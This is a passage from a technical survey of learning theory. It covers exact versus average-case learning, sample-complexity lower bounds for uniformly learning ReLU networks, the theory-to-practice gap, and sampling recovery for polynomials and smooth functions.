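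The earlier bound for finite classes supplies the other half of the picture. Let p now stand for the smallest disagreement between any two candidates. Every candidate except the target has an expected loss of at least p. If a learner outputs a candidate with an expected loss below p, it must have found the target exactly. Exact learning is thus average-case learning with ε set just below p, and it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once

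n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / p.

The necessary and sufficient numbers of samples differ by a factor of little more than the logarithm of the class size, so the large number needed for exactness comes almost entirely from 1/p. For the alarm under uniformly random readings, p is 2^(−20). Half a million samples are too few for some set of triggers, and 17.7 million are enough for every set. The larger number is about 10,000 times the 1,686 samples needed for an expected loss of 1%, because 1% is about 10,000 times p. When inputs vary continuously, two candidates can differ on an arbitrarily small region, and a similar argument applies to uniform accuracy ε.

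György and colleagues show that the result also holds when the labels are balanced, unlike those in Proposition 3.1, where the learner sees only zeros. In their example, each input is a string of d bits, split into two halves that are each read as a binary number. One candidate answers "yes" when the left number is at least as large as the right number, and the other answers "yes" only when it is strictly larger. Both are linear classifiers, and under the uniform distribution both say "yes" to about half of all inputs. They differ only when the two numbers are equal, which has probability 2^(−d/2), so a learner needs on the order of 2^(d/2) samples to tell them apart. For two 10-bit numbers, a tie occurs on average once in 1,024 draws. For two 32-bit numbers, it takes about 3 billion draws to have an even chance of seeing a tie.

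Ties may be much more common in use than in training. Suppose a bank's program must approve a withdrawal when the balance is at least as large as the amount. If it learned "larger than" from random pairs of numbers, its measured error rate would be practically zero, but it would refuse every customer who tried to withdraw their full balance. This example supports György and colleagues' concern about relying on the training distribution. It also suggests a simple remedy, because anyone who knows the intended rule would know to include ties in the training data.

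Theorem 3.2 guarantees only that a learner fails on at least one target in the class, so the learner may still succeed on a particular target. For example, a program that ignores the data and always returns "at least as large" learns that rule without any samples. Theorem 3.3 rules out such exceptions for symmetric learners, where a certain change to the training data produces the corresponding change in the learned function.

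Suppose a standard fully connected neural network is trained from random initial weights. Exchanging the left and right halves of every training input gives the same network with its inputs exchanged, and flipping every label gives the same network with its answers flipped. Because the initial weights are random, both statements are about the probability of getting each trained network. The exchange turns the rule "left ≥ right" into "right ≥ left", and the flip turns that into "right < left", which is the same as "left > right". Under the uniform distribution, the network is therefore equally likely to fail on "left ≥ right" and "left > right". With fewer than 2^(d/2)/2 samples, the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1/2, so each is at least 1/4.

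Transformers, the networks behind language models, distinguish between input positions, so the exchange of halves does not apply to them. But an untrained transformer treats the symbols 0 and 1 alike. Swapping them throughout the input turns "left ≥ right" into "left ≤ right", and flipping the labels gives "left > right" again.

The symmetry disappears once a model has useful prior knowledge. A language model whose training text explains both "at least" and "more than" does not start from a random state, and a user can tell it in words which of the two to apply. The theorem describes how hard it is to infer the rule from random labelled examples alone.

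### Choosing the examples

Angluin's learners use queries instead of random samples. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and receives its label. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole rule and receives either confirmation that the rule is correct or an input on which it is wrong.

For the alarm, 20 membership queries are enough, because the learner can switch on each sensor by itself and listen. Membership queries do not help with some other classes of the same size, such as the functions that output "yes" on exactly one 20-bit string and "no" on all others. Each query answered "no" eliminates only one string, so the learner may need 2^20 − 1 queries. Angluin proves that equivalence queries do not help with this class either if every proposal must belong to the class.

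Without that restriction, a learner that uses a majority vote needs far fewer queries. It proposes the rule whose answer at each input is the one most of the remaining candidates give. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so log₂|H| queries are enough. For the single-string rules, the majority answer is "no" at every input, and the first counterexample is the unknown string itself.

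| | Alarm rules | Single-string rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 2^20 | 2^20 |
| Random samples for an expected loss of 1%, any distribution, 95% confidence | 1,686 | 1,686 |
| Uniform samples for an even chance of seeing the deciding input, hardest case | about 727,000 | about 727,000 |
| Membership queries for exact identification | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Equivalence queries, any proposal allowed | at most 20 | 1 |

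The size of the class fixes the bound for average error, but it says little about the number of membership queries.

The majority vote also limits the errors of a learner that keeps learning while in use. The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote and drops every candidate that turns out to be wrong. According to Sutherland's notes, it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes on any sequence of inputs, even one that an opponent chooses. That is at most 20 mistakes for the alarm and 358 for linear classifiers on 20 bits. This may be good enough where mistakes are noticed and easy to correct. However, there is generally no way to know whether the learner has already made its last mistake. Keeping an explicit list of the remaining candidates is also infeasible for most large classes, as Angluin points out.

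Equivalence queries need someone who can check a rule on all inputs at once. Angluin considers it unreasonable to expect this of a human expert and describes a substitute, which is to test the i-th proposal on

(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2) / ε

random samples and accept it if it gets all of them right. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 tests. The probability of ever accepting a rule with an expected loss above ε is then at most δ/2 + δ/4 + …, which is δ. The substitute turns an exact learner into a PAC learner, because a rule can pass all the tests and still be wrong on rare inputs.

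A teacher who already knows the target can choose examples as well as answer questions. György and colleagues prove that for every linear classifier on a finite set of inputs with d variables, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which the maximum-margin classifier recovers the target exactly. For 20 bits, that is at most 42 examples. So few are enough because only the examples closest to the separating plane determine where it lies. The weight vector is a weighted sum of differences between "yes" examples and "no" examples. By Carathéodory's theorem, d + 1 of these differences are enough, and each involves two examples.

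If the alarm has at least one trigger, 21 examples are enough to learn it: the reading with all sensors off and the 20 readings with one sensor on. The maximum-margin classifier trained on these examples gives weight 2 to each trigger and 0 to every other sensor, with b = −1, and is correct on all 1,048,576 readings.

Bousquet and Hanneke proved the same classifier optimal for average error, but it can need exponentially many examples to be exact when nobody selects them. In György and colleagues' experiments on comparing two numbers, the number of random examples it needed to be exact grew exponentially with the length of the numbers, even though they drew the examples only from inputs closest to the separating plane.

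Teaching sets have practical limits too. Each set suits one learner, and György and colleagues expect a neural network to do very poorly when trained on a set built for the maximum-margin classifier. More powerful learners need larger sets, which may be infeasible to compute. Training can also be slow. When György and colleagues trained a linear classifier by gradient descent on a good teaching set, the time it took to become exact grew exponentially with the length of the numbers.

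Counting examples can also be misleading when their choice may depend on the target. *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2024) shows that the sampling distribution alone can reveal the answer. The distribution can encode a string of q bits by making input i twice as likely when bit i is 1 as when it is 0. With on the order of q² log q samples, the learner can recover the string from the input frequencies without using any labels. This is harmless when training a model on a known algorithm, but someone trying to discover an unknown rule can use neither this trick nor a teaching set, though queries may be available.

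### Whether general AI needs exact learning

György and colleagues go beyond their theorems to argue that AI systems which reason deductively must be correct on every well-formed input, and that researchers should aim for exact learning instead of good average performance. They limit this argument to tasks where rules determine the right answer, such as arithmetic, logic or calculating an insurance payout. They exclude image and speech recognition, where only data define the correct output. Their main reason is that the developers of a general-purpose system do not know which inputs its users will supply, so they must prepare for every possible distribution.

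The paper dates from June 2025, and the failures it lists come from studies published between 2023 and 2025. They include errors in counting, simple ciphers and word problems about family relations, and a 0.6% success rate for GPT-4 on travel planning. These results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which have produced computer-checked proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades. György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported problems, but add that people have always found new ones of the same kind. One would expect this if training on examples can never remove the last errors, but also if each generation of models simply makes fewer errors than the one before.

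The recent proofs do not show that the models are exact either, because a system can produce many wrong attempts and keep the one that passes the checker. György and colleagues discuss this as a counter-argument, using AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, as an example. In such a system, a mistake by the learned part wastes time but cannot produce a wrong result. They reply that this works only where the problem is already in symbolic form. A problem in ordinary language must first go through a learned translator, and the checker cannot verify that the translation is faithful. They cite a 2025 system whose translations were correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46% on unfamiliar ones. Those figures are probably out of date too, but a mistranslation can still lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

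György and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a model can get much closer to exactness without a new kind of learning. They trained a small transformer on logic puzzles that give facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows. Earlier work had found that a network trained to answer directly did almost perfectly on puzzles from the generator used in training and much worse on puzzles from another. György and colleagues instead trained the model to write out each deduction before answering. Its accuracy was 100% on 2,048 puzzles from the training generator and 99.9% on 2,048 from the other. They rightly count this as falling short of exact learning, and even from the perfect score we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.15%. Still, training the model to write out its deductions removed most of the failure that they attribute to statistical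 learning.

They also consider the counter-argument that continued improvement on benchmarks may make models reliable enough for all practical purposes. They answer that as AI systems gain more freedom to act, even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to demand very low error rates where the harm is large, but it does not apply to every deductive task. One wrong shipping cost in a billion orders is tolerable. People are the usual standard for general intelligence, and they make mistakes in arithmetic and manage by checking important results. The theorems prove that a good average score on random inputs does not establish exactness, but not that general intelligence requires exactness. The paper's case for that requirement rests on a judgement about which errors are acceptable.

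Finally, exactness is hard to confirm. To check by testing alone that a network compares two 10-bit numbers correctly, one must run it on all 1,048,576 pairs, which is easy. For two 32-bit numbers there are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests per second. György and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and point to formal verification, which analyzes the network's structure instead of running it on each input. They also argue that exactness is a useful goal for designing learning methods even when nobody can verify that a particular model has reached it.

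## How many samples it takes to learn a ReLU network uniformly

The number of samples needed to learn a rule on bit strings exactly depends on how rarely the two most similar candidate rules differ. ReLU networks with continuous inputs present the same difficulty, because two networks can be equal everywhere except in a tiny region, where one has a narrow bump. Berner and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the number of samples that any learner needs to reach uniform accuracy ε, knowing in advance only that the target is a ReLU network of a certain size.

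### What the learner may do

The target class consists of ReLU networks with d inputs between 0 and 1, one output, L layers of weights and at most B units in each hidden layer. A constant c limits the weights, since otherwise the network could be arbitrarily steep. In the simplest version, no single weight or bias exceeds c in absolute value. A stricter version requires the squares of the weights in each layer to add up to at most c². The learner knows d, L, B and c, but not the weights.

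The model otherwise places few limits on the learner. The learner receives exact values of the target at m sample points. It chooses these points itself, and each choice may depend on the values it has already seen, as with Angluin's membership queries. It may use random numbers, in which case m is the average number of samples. Its computing time is unlimited, and the function it returns need not be a network. It is judged by its expected error on the target for which that error is largest.

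A lower bound in this model covers gradient descent on random data, active learning and any future method. Berner and colleagues note that the bound also holds if the learner sees derivatives of the target at the sample points instead of values. They justify the target class by arguing that a method that represents its answer as a neural network should at least succeed when the target is such a network. The class also fits cases where one network learns to imitate another, or where someone copies a model by querying it.

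### The lower bound

Suppose the networks have at least three layers and the hidden layers have at least 3d units. Then for every learner there is a target in the class on which its expected L^p error is at least

C · m^(−1/p − 1/d),

where C depends on p, d, L, B and c but not on m. For the uniform norm, 1/p is zero and the bound becomes C · m^(−1/d). With hidden layers of width exactly 3d and no weight above c, uniform accuracy ε therefore requires

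m ≥ [ c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / (1536 · d · ε) ]^d.

Halving ε multiplies this number by 2^d. Adding a layer multiplies it by (3dc)^d, which is about 2 × 10^29 for 15 inputs and c = 2. In narrower networks, B/3, rounded down, replaces d in the exponent, so a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of width 30 still has a rate of m^(−1/10).

Because of the 1/p term, the formula would allow a learner with 15 inputs to halve its L^2 error with 3.4 times as many samples, but halving the uniform error takes 32,768 times as many.

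Unlike the similar bound by Ding and colleagues for one training method, this one holds for every method, because the targets themselves have bumps.

### Why some bump always escapes

The proof uses a function shaped like a pyramid. It has height h at a centre y and falls to zero within a distance 1/M:

b(x) = h · max(0, 1 − M·(|x₁ − y₁| + … + |x_d − y_d|)).

A small ReLU network can compute it. For a single input, with t = x₁ − y₁, the expression

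½ · max(0, t + 1/M) − max(0, t)

is zero up to t = −1/M, rises to a peak of 1/(2M) at t = 0 and then falls without end. The first hidden layer computes the two parts for every input. The second hidden layer adds them up, subtracts a constant so that the sum is positive only near y, and replaces negative values with zero. A third unit per input supplies the constant, which is why the construction needs a width of 3d.

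The condition is L ≥ 3 because two hidden layers and an output layer make three layers of weights. With at least two inputs, a network with one hidden layer cannot produce an isolated bump, because each unit bends the function along a whole line or plane across the input space.

Each further layer makes the pyramid steeper by adding up 3d copies of it and multiplying the total by c. If no weight exceeds c, the slope S = hM can reach at least c^L·(3d)^(L−1)/(12d).

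We divide the input cube into k^d equal cells, with k just large enough that there are more cells than samples. A pyramid that fits into one cell has M = 2k and height h = S/(2k). Suppose first that the target is zero everywhere. The learner queries m points, receives m zeros and returns some function g. At least one cell has no sample inside it. If the target is instead a pyramid in that cell, or the same pyramid turned upside down, the learner still receives only zeros, so it queries the same points and returns g again. At the centre of the cell, one of these two targets has the value h and the other −h, so g is off by at least h for one of them. The learner's worst error is therefore at least S/(2k), which is of order S·m^(−1/d).

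Adaptive choice does not help because the learner has nothing to adapt to. Every answer is zero until it hits the pyramid.

When a learner uses random numbers, there may be no cell that is certain to stay empty, so we place the pyramid in a random cell and turn it upside down with probability one half. Once the random numbers are fixed, the learner is deterministic and leaves at least k^d − m cells empty. If the pyramid is in one of these, the learner's error averaged over the two signs is at least h. Averaged over all cells and signs, its error is therefore at least (1 − m/k^d)·h, which is h/2 when there are twice as many cells as samples. This bound holds for every outcome of the random numbers, so it also holds on average over them, and at least one pyramid must cause an expected error that large.

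For other values of p, the L^p norm depends on the pyramid's width as well as its height. The pyramid occupies a fraction of the cube of order 1/m, which multiplies its L^p norm by a factor of order m^(−1/p). This factor accounts for the other part of the exponent.

### An example with 15 inputs

For ε = 1/1024, the bound simplifies to

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10^160. Berner and colleagues point out that this exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe, usually put at around 10^80.

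The figure is so large in large part because the limit on the weights is loose. Seven layers of width 45 with weights up to 2 can produce a slope of 5.9 billion, so a pyramid of height 1/1024 can have a half-width of 1.7 × 10^(−13). Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10^(−8) apart, so a computer using them would miss most of these pyramids. There are only about 10^135 different inputs with 15 coordinates stored as 32-bit numbers, and sampling every one would take fewer samples than the theorem requires. The theorem assumes that inputs are real numbers of unlimited precision. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026) studies finite precision for networks with a smooth unit.

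The stricter limit on the weights is more realistic. If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 4, the pyramids have a moderate slope of 1.4 along each input, and the theorem requires about 7 × 10^15 samples. The theorem's constants are far from the best possible. Counting cells directly, as above, shows that a deterministic learner needs about 9 × 10^42 samples.

If the squares add up to at most 1, the theorem's formula gives less than one sample, which is uninformative. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strong limits on the weights, the exponential growth appears only for very small ε. But the direct count is still useful here. With five cells along each axis, a pyramid of slope 0.011 reaches a height of 0.0011, just above 1/1024, and there are 5^15 cells, or about 30 billion. So even very flat networks take a very large number of samples to learn to this accuracy,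 because a 15-dimensional cube has so many separate places where a bump could be.

### A matching upper bound

A simple method shows that the rate m^(−1/d) is the right one. Divide the cube into m cells, sample the target at the centre of each and use that value throughout the cell. The error is at most the target's Lipschitz constant times the distance from the centre to a corner. Under the stricter limit on the weights, the Lipschitz constant is at most c^L, because no layer can stretch distances by more than c. Berner and colleagues conclude that

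m ≤ (√d · c^L / ε)^d

samples are enough.

The upper and lower bounds on the best possible error depend on m, c and L in the same way, but differ by a factor that depends on d. For 15 inputs, the errors in the two published bounds differ by a factor of about 45,000, so the corresponding sample numbers differ by 70 orders of magnitude. In the example with c = 2, the upper bound is 4 × 10^85 samples and the published lower bound is 7 × 10^15. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is optimal, but add that the difference hardly matters in practice when the lower bound is already impractically large.

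This crude method doesn't use the fact that the target is a network, so it would work equally well for any function with the same Lipschitz constant. For uniform accuracy in the worst case, then, knowing that the target has a few thousand weights barely improves the rate over knowing only its Lipschitz constant.

### Average error needs far fewer samples

Because the networks have few weights, the number of samples needed for a small L^2 error does not grow exponentially with d. The usual proof uses the pseudodimension, which extends the VC dimension from yes/no functions to real-valued ones. If a class of bounded functions has pseudodimension D, some learner reaches an expected squared loss of η with on the order of D/η² samples. For ReLU networks, D is at most of the order of the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor.

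In the example with weights up to 2, an L^2 error of 1/1024 takes far fewer samples than uniform accuracy 1/1024. Suppose the learner also knows that the target's values lie between −1 and 1. The pyramids in the proof satisfy this condition, so uniform accuracy 1/1024 still requires 10^160 samples. Rounding each of the network's 11,116 weights and biases to one of about 2.4 × 10^17 values changes no output by more than 1/2048. This leaves a finite set of candidates, and the logarithm of its size is about 445,000. A version of the finite-class bound for squared loss then shows that fewer than 10^13 random samples are enough for an L^2 error of 1/1024 with 95% confidence.

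Ten trillion samples is still far more than anyone would collect for such a small network. The number comes from a worst-case guarantee of high accuracy, and training usually needs far fewer samples. But the number grows only in proportion to 1/ε² and, roughly, to the number of weights. Ten times the accuracy requires about a hundred times as many samples, whereas uniform accuracy requires 10^15 times as many for the same improvement.

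Missing a pyramid hardly affects the L^2 error because the pyramid fills so little of the input space. With 15 inputs, a pyramid of height 1 that just fits into a cube half as wide as the input space occupies 2^(−15)/15! of the total volume, or about 2 × 10^(−17).

### The experiments

Berner and colleagues also tested how standard training performs. They generated "teacher" networks by drawing every weight at random between −0.5 and 0.5, then trained "student" networks on the teachers' outputs. The teachers had five layers of width 32 and either one or three inputs, with 40 teachers for each number of inputs. The students had widths of 32, 512 or 2,048 and trained on four sample sizes, from 100 to 100,000. The researchers ran each combination with three batch sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 8,640 training runs.

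For each sample size, the reported results use the training settings with the smallest error on the hardest of the 40 teachers. The uniform error was clearly larger than the average errors. With 100 samples, the run that gave the best worst-case result had an average absolute error of 0.00024, an L^2 error of 0.00039 and a largest error of 0.0027. The largest error occurred at a spike of the teacher between two samples, as in the proof. With one input, the uniform error also seemed to level off as the number of samples grew.

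This levelling off probably happens because the training method fails to use information that the samples contain. The theorem does not explain it. For one input, the theorem's lower bound falls in proportion to 1/m, and joining neighbouring samples with straight lines would keep getting more accurate as the gaps between them shrink.

The random teachers were also much easier to learn than the worst network in their class. For networks with one input, five layers, width 32 and weights up to 0.5, the theorem gives a worst-case error of at least 0.21 with 100 samples. The largest error for any of the 40 random teachers was 0.0027, about 80 times smaller. The experiment confirms that spikes cause the largest errors in practice, but suggests that random networks rarely have spikes as bad as those in the proof.

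The measured maxima may be too low, because 16.8 million random test points across three inputs are only about as dense as a grid with 256 points along each axis. Testing more teachers could only raise the worst error, while better training methods could lower it. Three inputs are also too few to show the exponential growth that makes the theorem notable.

### The theory-to-practice gap

The result is part of research on the difference between what neural networks can represent and what anyone can learn from samples. Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter observed this difference in experiments and called it the theory-to-practice gap. Many theorems show that a network with few weights can approximate a given function very well, but not how to find the weights.

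*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proves that learning a function from samples can require many more samples than the number of weights needed to approximate it. The paper considers all functions that networks with n weights can approximate to uniform accuracy n^(−α), for every n. A large α means that the accuracy improves quickly as the network grows. For this class, the uniform error of the best learner with m samples falls more slowly than m^(−α). Polynomials do not have this gap, because for functions that they approximate well, a learner can achieve with m samples about the same accuracy as the best polynomial with m coefficients.

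For networks with at most ℓ layers and weights of bounded size, where ℓ is at least 3, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that the best possible uniform error falls like m^(−β) with

β = (1/d) · α / (α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋),

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. This never exceeds 1/d, however large α is. Take ten inputs, α = 10 and four layers. A network can then halve its error with 7% more weights, but a learner needs 4,096 times as many samples to be sure of halving its error. If the number of layers is unlimited, β is zero.

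There is also a gap in the L^2 norm, but it does not widen as the number of inputs grows. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best achievable L^2 error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(2+2/α)), so in the same example a learner can halve its error with about 4.6 times as many samples.

They conclude that deep learning is unsuitable where high uniform accuracy matters, at least if all we know is that networks approximate the target well. But users in science and engineering usually know more than that about the target, such as an equation it satisfies.

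Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extended the result to every L^p norm. The rate β is at most

1/p + (1/d) · α / (α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋),

and hence at most 1/p + 1/d. For the L^2 norm the previous limit was 3/2 for any number of inputs, while the new one approaches 1/2 as d grows. The exponent 1/2 is familiar from Monte Carlo methods, which estimate averages from random samples. Whether the new limit is the best possible is an open question.

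The proof needs only one bump, with a random position and sign. Each of the m samples is the center of a cube that extends m^(−1/d)/4 in every direction. Together these cubes fill at most half of the input space, so a random point lies outside all of them with probability at least one half. When it does, the learner cannot detect a bump around that point. This replaces a more complicated argument that uses many bumps at once.

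Grohs and colleagues also apply the argument to operator learning, where the input is a function. For example, a model might receive the temperature at every point of a metal plate and predict the temperature at one point an hour later. Describing such an input completely takes infinitely many numbers. Two common designs are Fourier neural operators and DeepONets. A DeepONet takes a finite set of measurements of the input function and passes them to an ordinary network.

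An operator may depend on only d features of its input function, and learning it is then at least as hard as learning a function of d variables. Since d can be arbitrarily large, the 1/d term disappears and the L^p rate is at most 1/p. For the uniform norm, the 1/p term disappears too. If the set of input functions is convex and infinite-dimensional, no learner can guarantee an error of at most C·m^(−β) for any positive β. The guaranteed error may still shrink, but more slowly than any power of m. If it were proportional to 1/log m, for example, halving it would require squaring the number of samples.

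The limit does not apply if a few numbers describe all the inputs that matter. If three parameters determine the initial temperature of the plate, the problem has three inputs, even if the model receives a full temperature map.

### Whether hard targets are typical

These lower bounds all concern the worst target in a class. A learner may still do well on nearly all the others, as with the rules on bit strings. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of typical targets to later work.

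The same construction applies to any network u with hidden layers of width B, provided the class allows width B + 3d. The additional units can compute a pyramid that is zero at every sample, and the output layer can add it to u or subtract it from u. All three networks belong to the class and agree on the samples, so no learner can tell a target of moderate size apart from these variants. A learner may well be right about u, but it cannot guarantee this from the samples and the limit on network size alone. This is a serious obstacle to a formal guarantee, but for someone who only wants good predictions, its importance depends on how often real targets have such bumps.

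Random networks are one possible model of a typical target, and they are far less steep than the worst case. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) shows that wide random ReLU networks have a Lipschitz constant of order C^L·√d, up to logarithmic factors, for a constant C. The width does not appear in this expression, whereas the largest slope in the class with weights up to c grows like the width to the power L − 1. A smaller slope makes the possible bumps smaller, but it does not by itself improve the rate of m^(−1/d), as the example with slope 0.011 showed. Proving a better rate would require showing that random networks seldom have isolated bumps at all.

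Existing results on learning random networks concern average error. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) gives algorithms for random networks of fixed depth whose running time is polynomial in the network's size for each fixed error ε. For two-layer networks, the exponent of that polynomial grows like 1/ε², so halving ε raises the running time to about its fourth power. The paper leaves open whether any algorithm's running time can also be polynomial in 1/ε, even for two-layer ReLU networks with two hidden units.

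The answer also depends on how the inputs are chosen. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows that learning random networks remains computationally hard if the distribution of inputs can depend on the network's weights. Like all such results on computing time, this one relies on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. It is not known whether a typical network is hard to learn in the uniform norm from freely chosen samples.

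Prior knowledge about the target can remove the difficulty. A polynomial in one variable of degree below m is determined everywhere by m exact values, so no bump between the sample points can go undetected. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) gives an example that involves neural networks. If a fixed set of n functions with a limited range of frequencies approximates the target well, training on a number of samples polynomial in n, up to a logarithmic factor, recovers the target accurately. Berner and colleagues point out that such methods fix most of the network's weights in advance and so differ greatly from ordinary deep learning.

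### When a small average error is expensive too

The L^2 sample bounds guarantee only that some learner succeeds, and that learner may have to search through all networks of a given size, which could take far too long. According to a 2022 result that Berner and colleagues cite, under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size, even to within a small squared loss on normally distributed inputs.

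Efficient algorithms exist for simpler networks. Two papers from October 2026 settle the long-standing question of whether networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and positive output weights can be learned in polynomial time. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of hidden units and 1/ε. Earlier methods were slower than polynomial in at least one of these. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) proves a similar result that also covers targets outside this class. Positive output weights make the network's function convex, so it cannot rise and then fall as a bump does.

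Fast training can also end in a poor solution. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies where gradient descent can settle. Gradient descent moves the weights in steps, and large steps overshoot a minimum where the training loss curves sharply. With step size η, gradient descent can remain near a minimum only if the largest curvature there is at most 2/η. Researchers have long suspected that networks at these flat minima predict well on new data.

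Liang and colleagues show that for networks with one hidden layer and inputs drawn uniformly from a ball, the generalisation gap of flat solutions shrinks as samples are added, but slowly. With n samples and d-dimensional inputs, the largest gap over all flat solutions can be of order n^(−2/(d+1)). When d = 10, halving a gap of this size takes about 45 times as many samples. If training instead penalises large weights (weight decay), the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors.

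The reason is similar to the bump argument. A network with one hidden layer cannot form an isolated bump in the middle of the ball, but it can have a unit that is active only on a small cap at the ball's edge. Such a unit affects few training points, so it can have large weights without changing the curvature of the loss much. In high dimensions, most of the ball's volume lies near its surface, and there is room for exponentially many separate caps. Units active on these caps can together produce a large average error as well as a large maximum error.

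Liang and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy samples of a linear function with ten inputs. With large steps and no weight decay, the units ended up active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.1. With smaller steps and weight decay, the error was 0.055. In another experiment, with five inputs and up to 512 samples, the error without weight decay fell roughly like n^(−0.1), where n is the number of samples, so halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5), so four times as much data was enough to halve it.

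## Functions that can be learned uniformly from an affordable number of samples

ReLU networks are hard to learn uniformly because two of them can agree at every sample and still differ by a bump elsewhere. In many other classes, functions that agree at the samples must also agree, or nearly agree, everywhere. Uniform accuracy may then require only a few more samples than a small average error does.

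### Polynomials

In one variable, m exact values determine a polynomial of degree below m, because two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than m − 1 points. Similarly, a sum of sine and cosine waves with frequencies up to n has 2n + 1 coefficients, and 2n + 1 values equally spaced over one period determine all of them.

*A survey on sampling recovery* (Dai and Temlyakov, 2026) also covers continuous periodic targets that are only close to such a sum. Let E be the smallest uniform error of any sum of waves with frequencies up to n. The sum that passes through the 2n + 1 values has a uniform error of at most C·ln(n + 1)·E, where C depends on neither n nor the target. Another formula, which uses 4n values, has a bound of the same form without the logarithm. A learner that knows the target is close to a sum of slow waves can therefore come close to the best such sum from about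 as many samples as the sum has coefficients.

With many variables, the number of coefficients becomes the obstacle. A polynomial of degree up to 3 in each of ten variables has 4^10, or about a million. Far fewer samples are enough if the polynomial is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. If at most v are nonzero, 2v exact values determine the polynomial, even if the learner does not know which terms are present. To see this, assign a prime number to each variable and sample at the points

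(2^(−i), 3^(−i), 5^(−i), …) for i = 0, 1, …, 2v − 1.

The term x₁²x₃ has the value (2²·5)^(−i) = 20^(−i) at the point with index i. Every other term has a different whole number in place of 20, because prime factorisation is unique. The difference between two candidates has at most 2v terms. If the difference is zero at all 2v points, its coefficients satisfy 2v linear equations whose only solution is zero, so the candidates are equal. Ten values are therefore enough to identify a polynomial with five terms in ten variables.

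This works only with exact arithmetic. At the last of the ten points, the product of all ten variables is about 5 × 10^(−89), so even a tiny rounding error would hide it. Practical methods use more samples at better points, and they need an efficient way to find the right terms. Dai and Temlyakov describe a method that fits every possible combination of v terms and keeps the best. Choosing five terms out of a million this way takes about 10^28 fits. They consider greedy algorithms more practical, because these add one term at a time and refit each time, so each step searches through at most a million terms.

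### Smooth functions and noisy labels

Suppose next that the learner knows only that the regression function has s bounded derivatives in d variables, and that the labels are noisy. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the fastest rates at which any learner can reduce its error on the worst such target as the number n of samples grows:

L^p error for finite p: n^(−s/(2s+d))

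uniform error: (log n / n)^(s/(2s+d))

The two rates differ only by a power of log n. A rough calculation explains both rates. One way to estimate the function at x is to fit a simple curve to the samples within distance r of x. The curve misses the true function by an amount of order r^s. The neighbourhood contains about n·r^d samples, so noise adds an error of order 1/√(n·r^d). The two errors balance when r is about n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives the rate for average error. A uniform guarantee has to cover about r^(−d) separate neighbourhoods, and noise will be unusually large in some of them. The largest of N independent noise terms is typically about √(2 ln N) times their standard deviation, which adds the logarithmic factor to the uniform rate.

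For smooth functions, the average error is hardly easier to control than the largest error, because a smooth function can have a small bump in every neighbourhood at once, each pointing up or down. No neighbourhood contains enough samples to show which way its bump points, so the learner makes errors of similar size throughout the input space. A ReLU network of fixed size has too few weights to form that many independent bumps, so the learner's average error can become small while a single large bump remains undetected.

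Uniform accuracy can require a very large number of samples even when its rate is close to the rate for average error. With ten variables, a million samples and smoothness s = 1, the rates are 0.32 for the average error and 0.39 for the maximum, ignoring constants. Halving either error takes about 4,096 times as many samples. With s = 10, the rates are 0.01 and 0.024, and halving either error takes about eight times as many. Smoothness has to be high relative to the number of variables before either kind of accuracy can be reached with a practical number of samples.

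### Kernels and the sum of small eigenvalues

A more flexible way to describe prior knowledge is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which measures the similarity of two inputs, and contains weighted sums of the functions k(x₁, ·), k(x₂, ·) and so on, together with their limits. For a given distribution of inputs, the kernel can usually be written as

k(x, x′) = μ₁e₁(x)e₁(x′) + μ₂e₂(x)e₂(x′) + …

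Here the eigenvalues μⱼ are positive and decreasing. The eigenfunctions eⱼ have mean square 1, and the product of any two different ones has mean zero. The squared norm of a function a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … is the sum of all aⱼ²/μⱼ, so a function with norm at most 1 can have only a small coefficient on any eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue. These eigenfunctions typically oscillate fastest.

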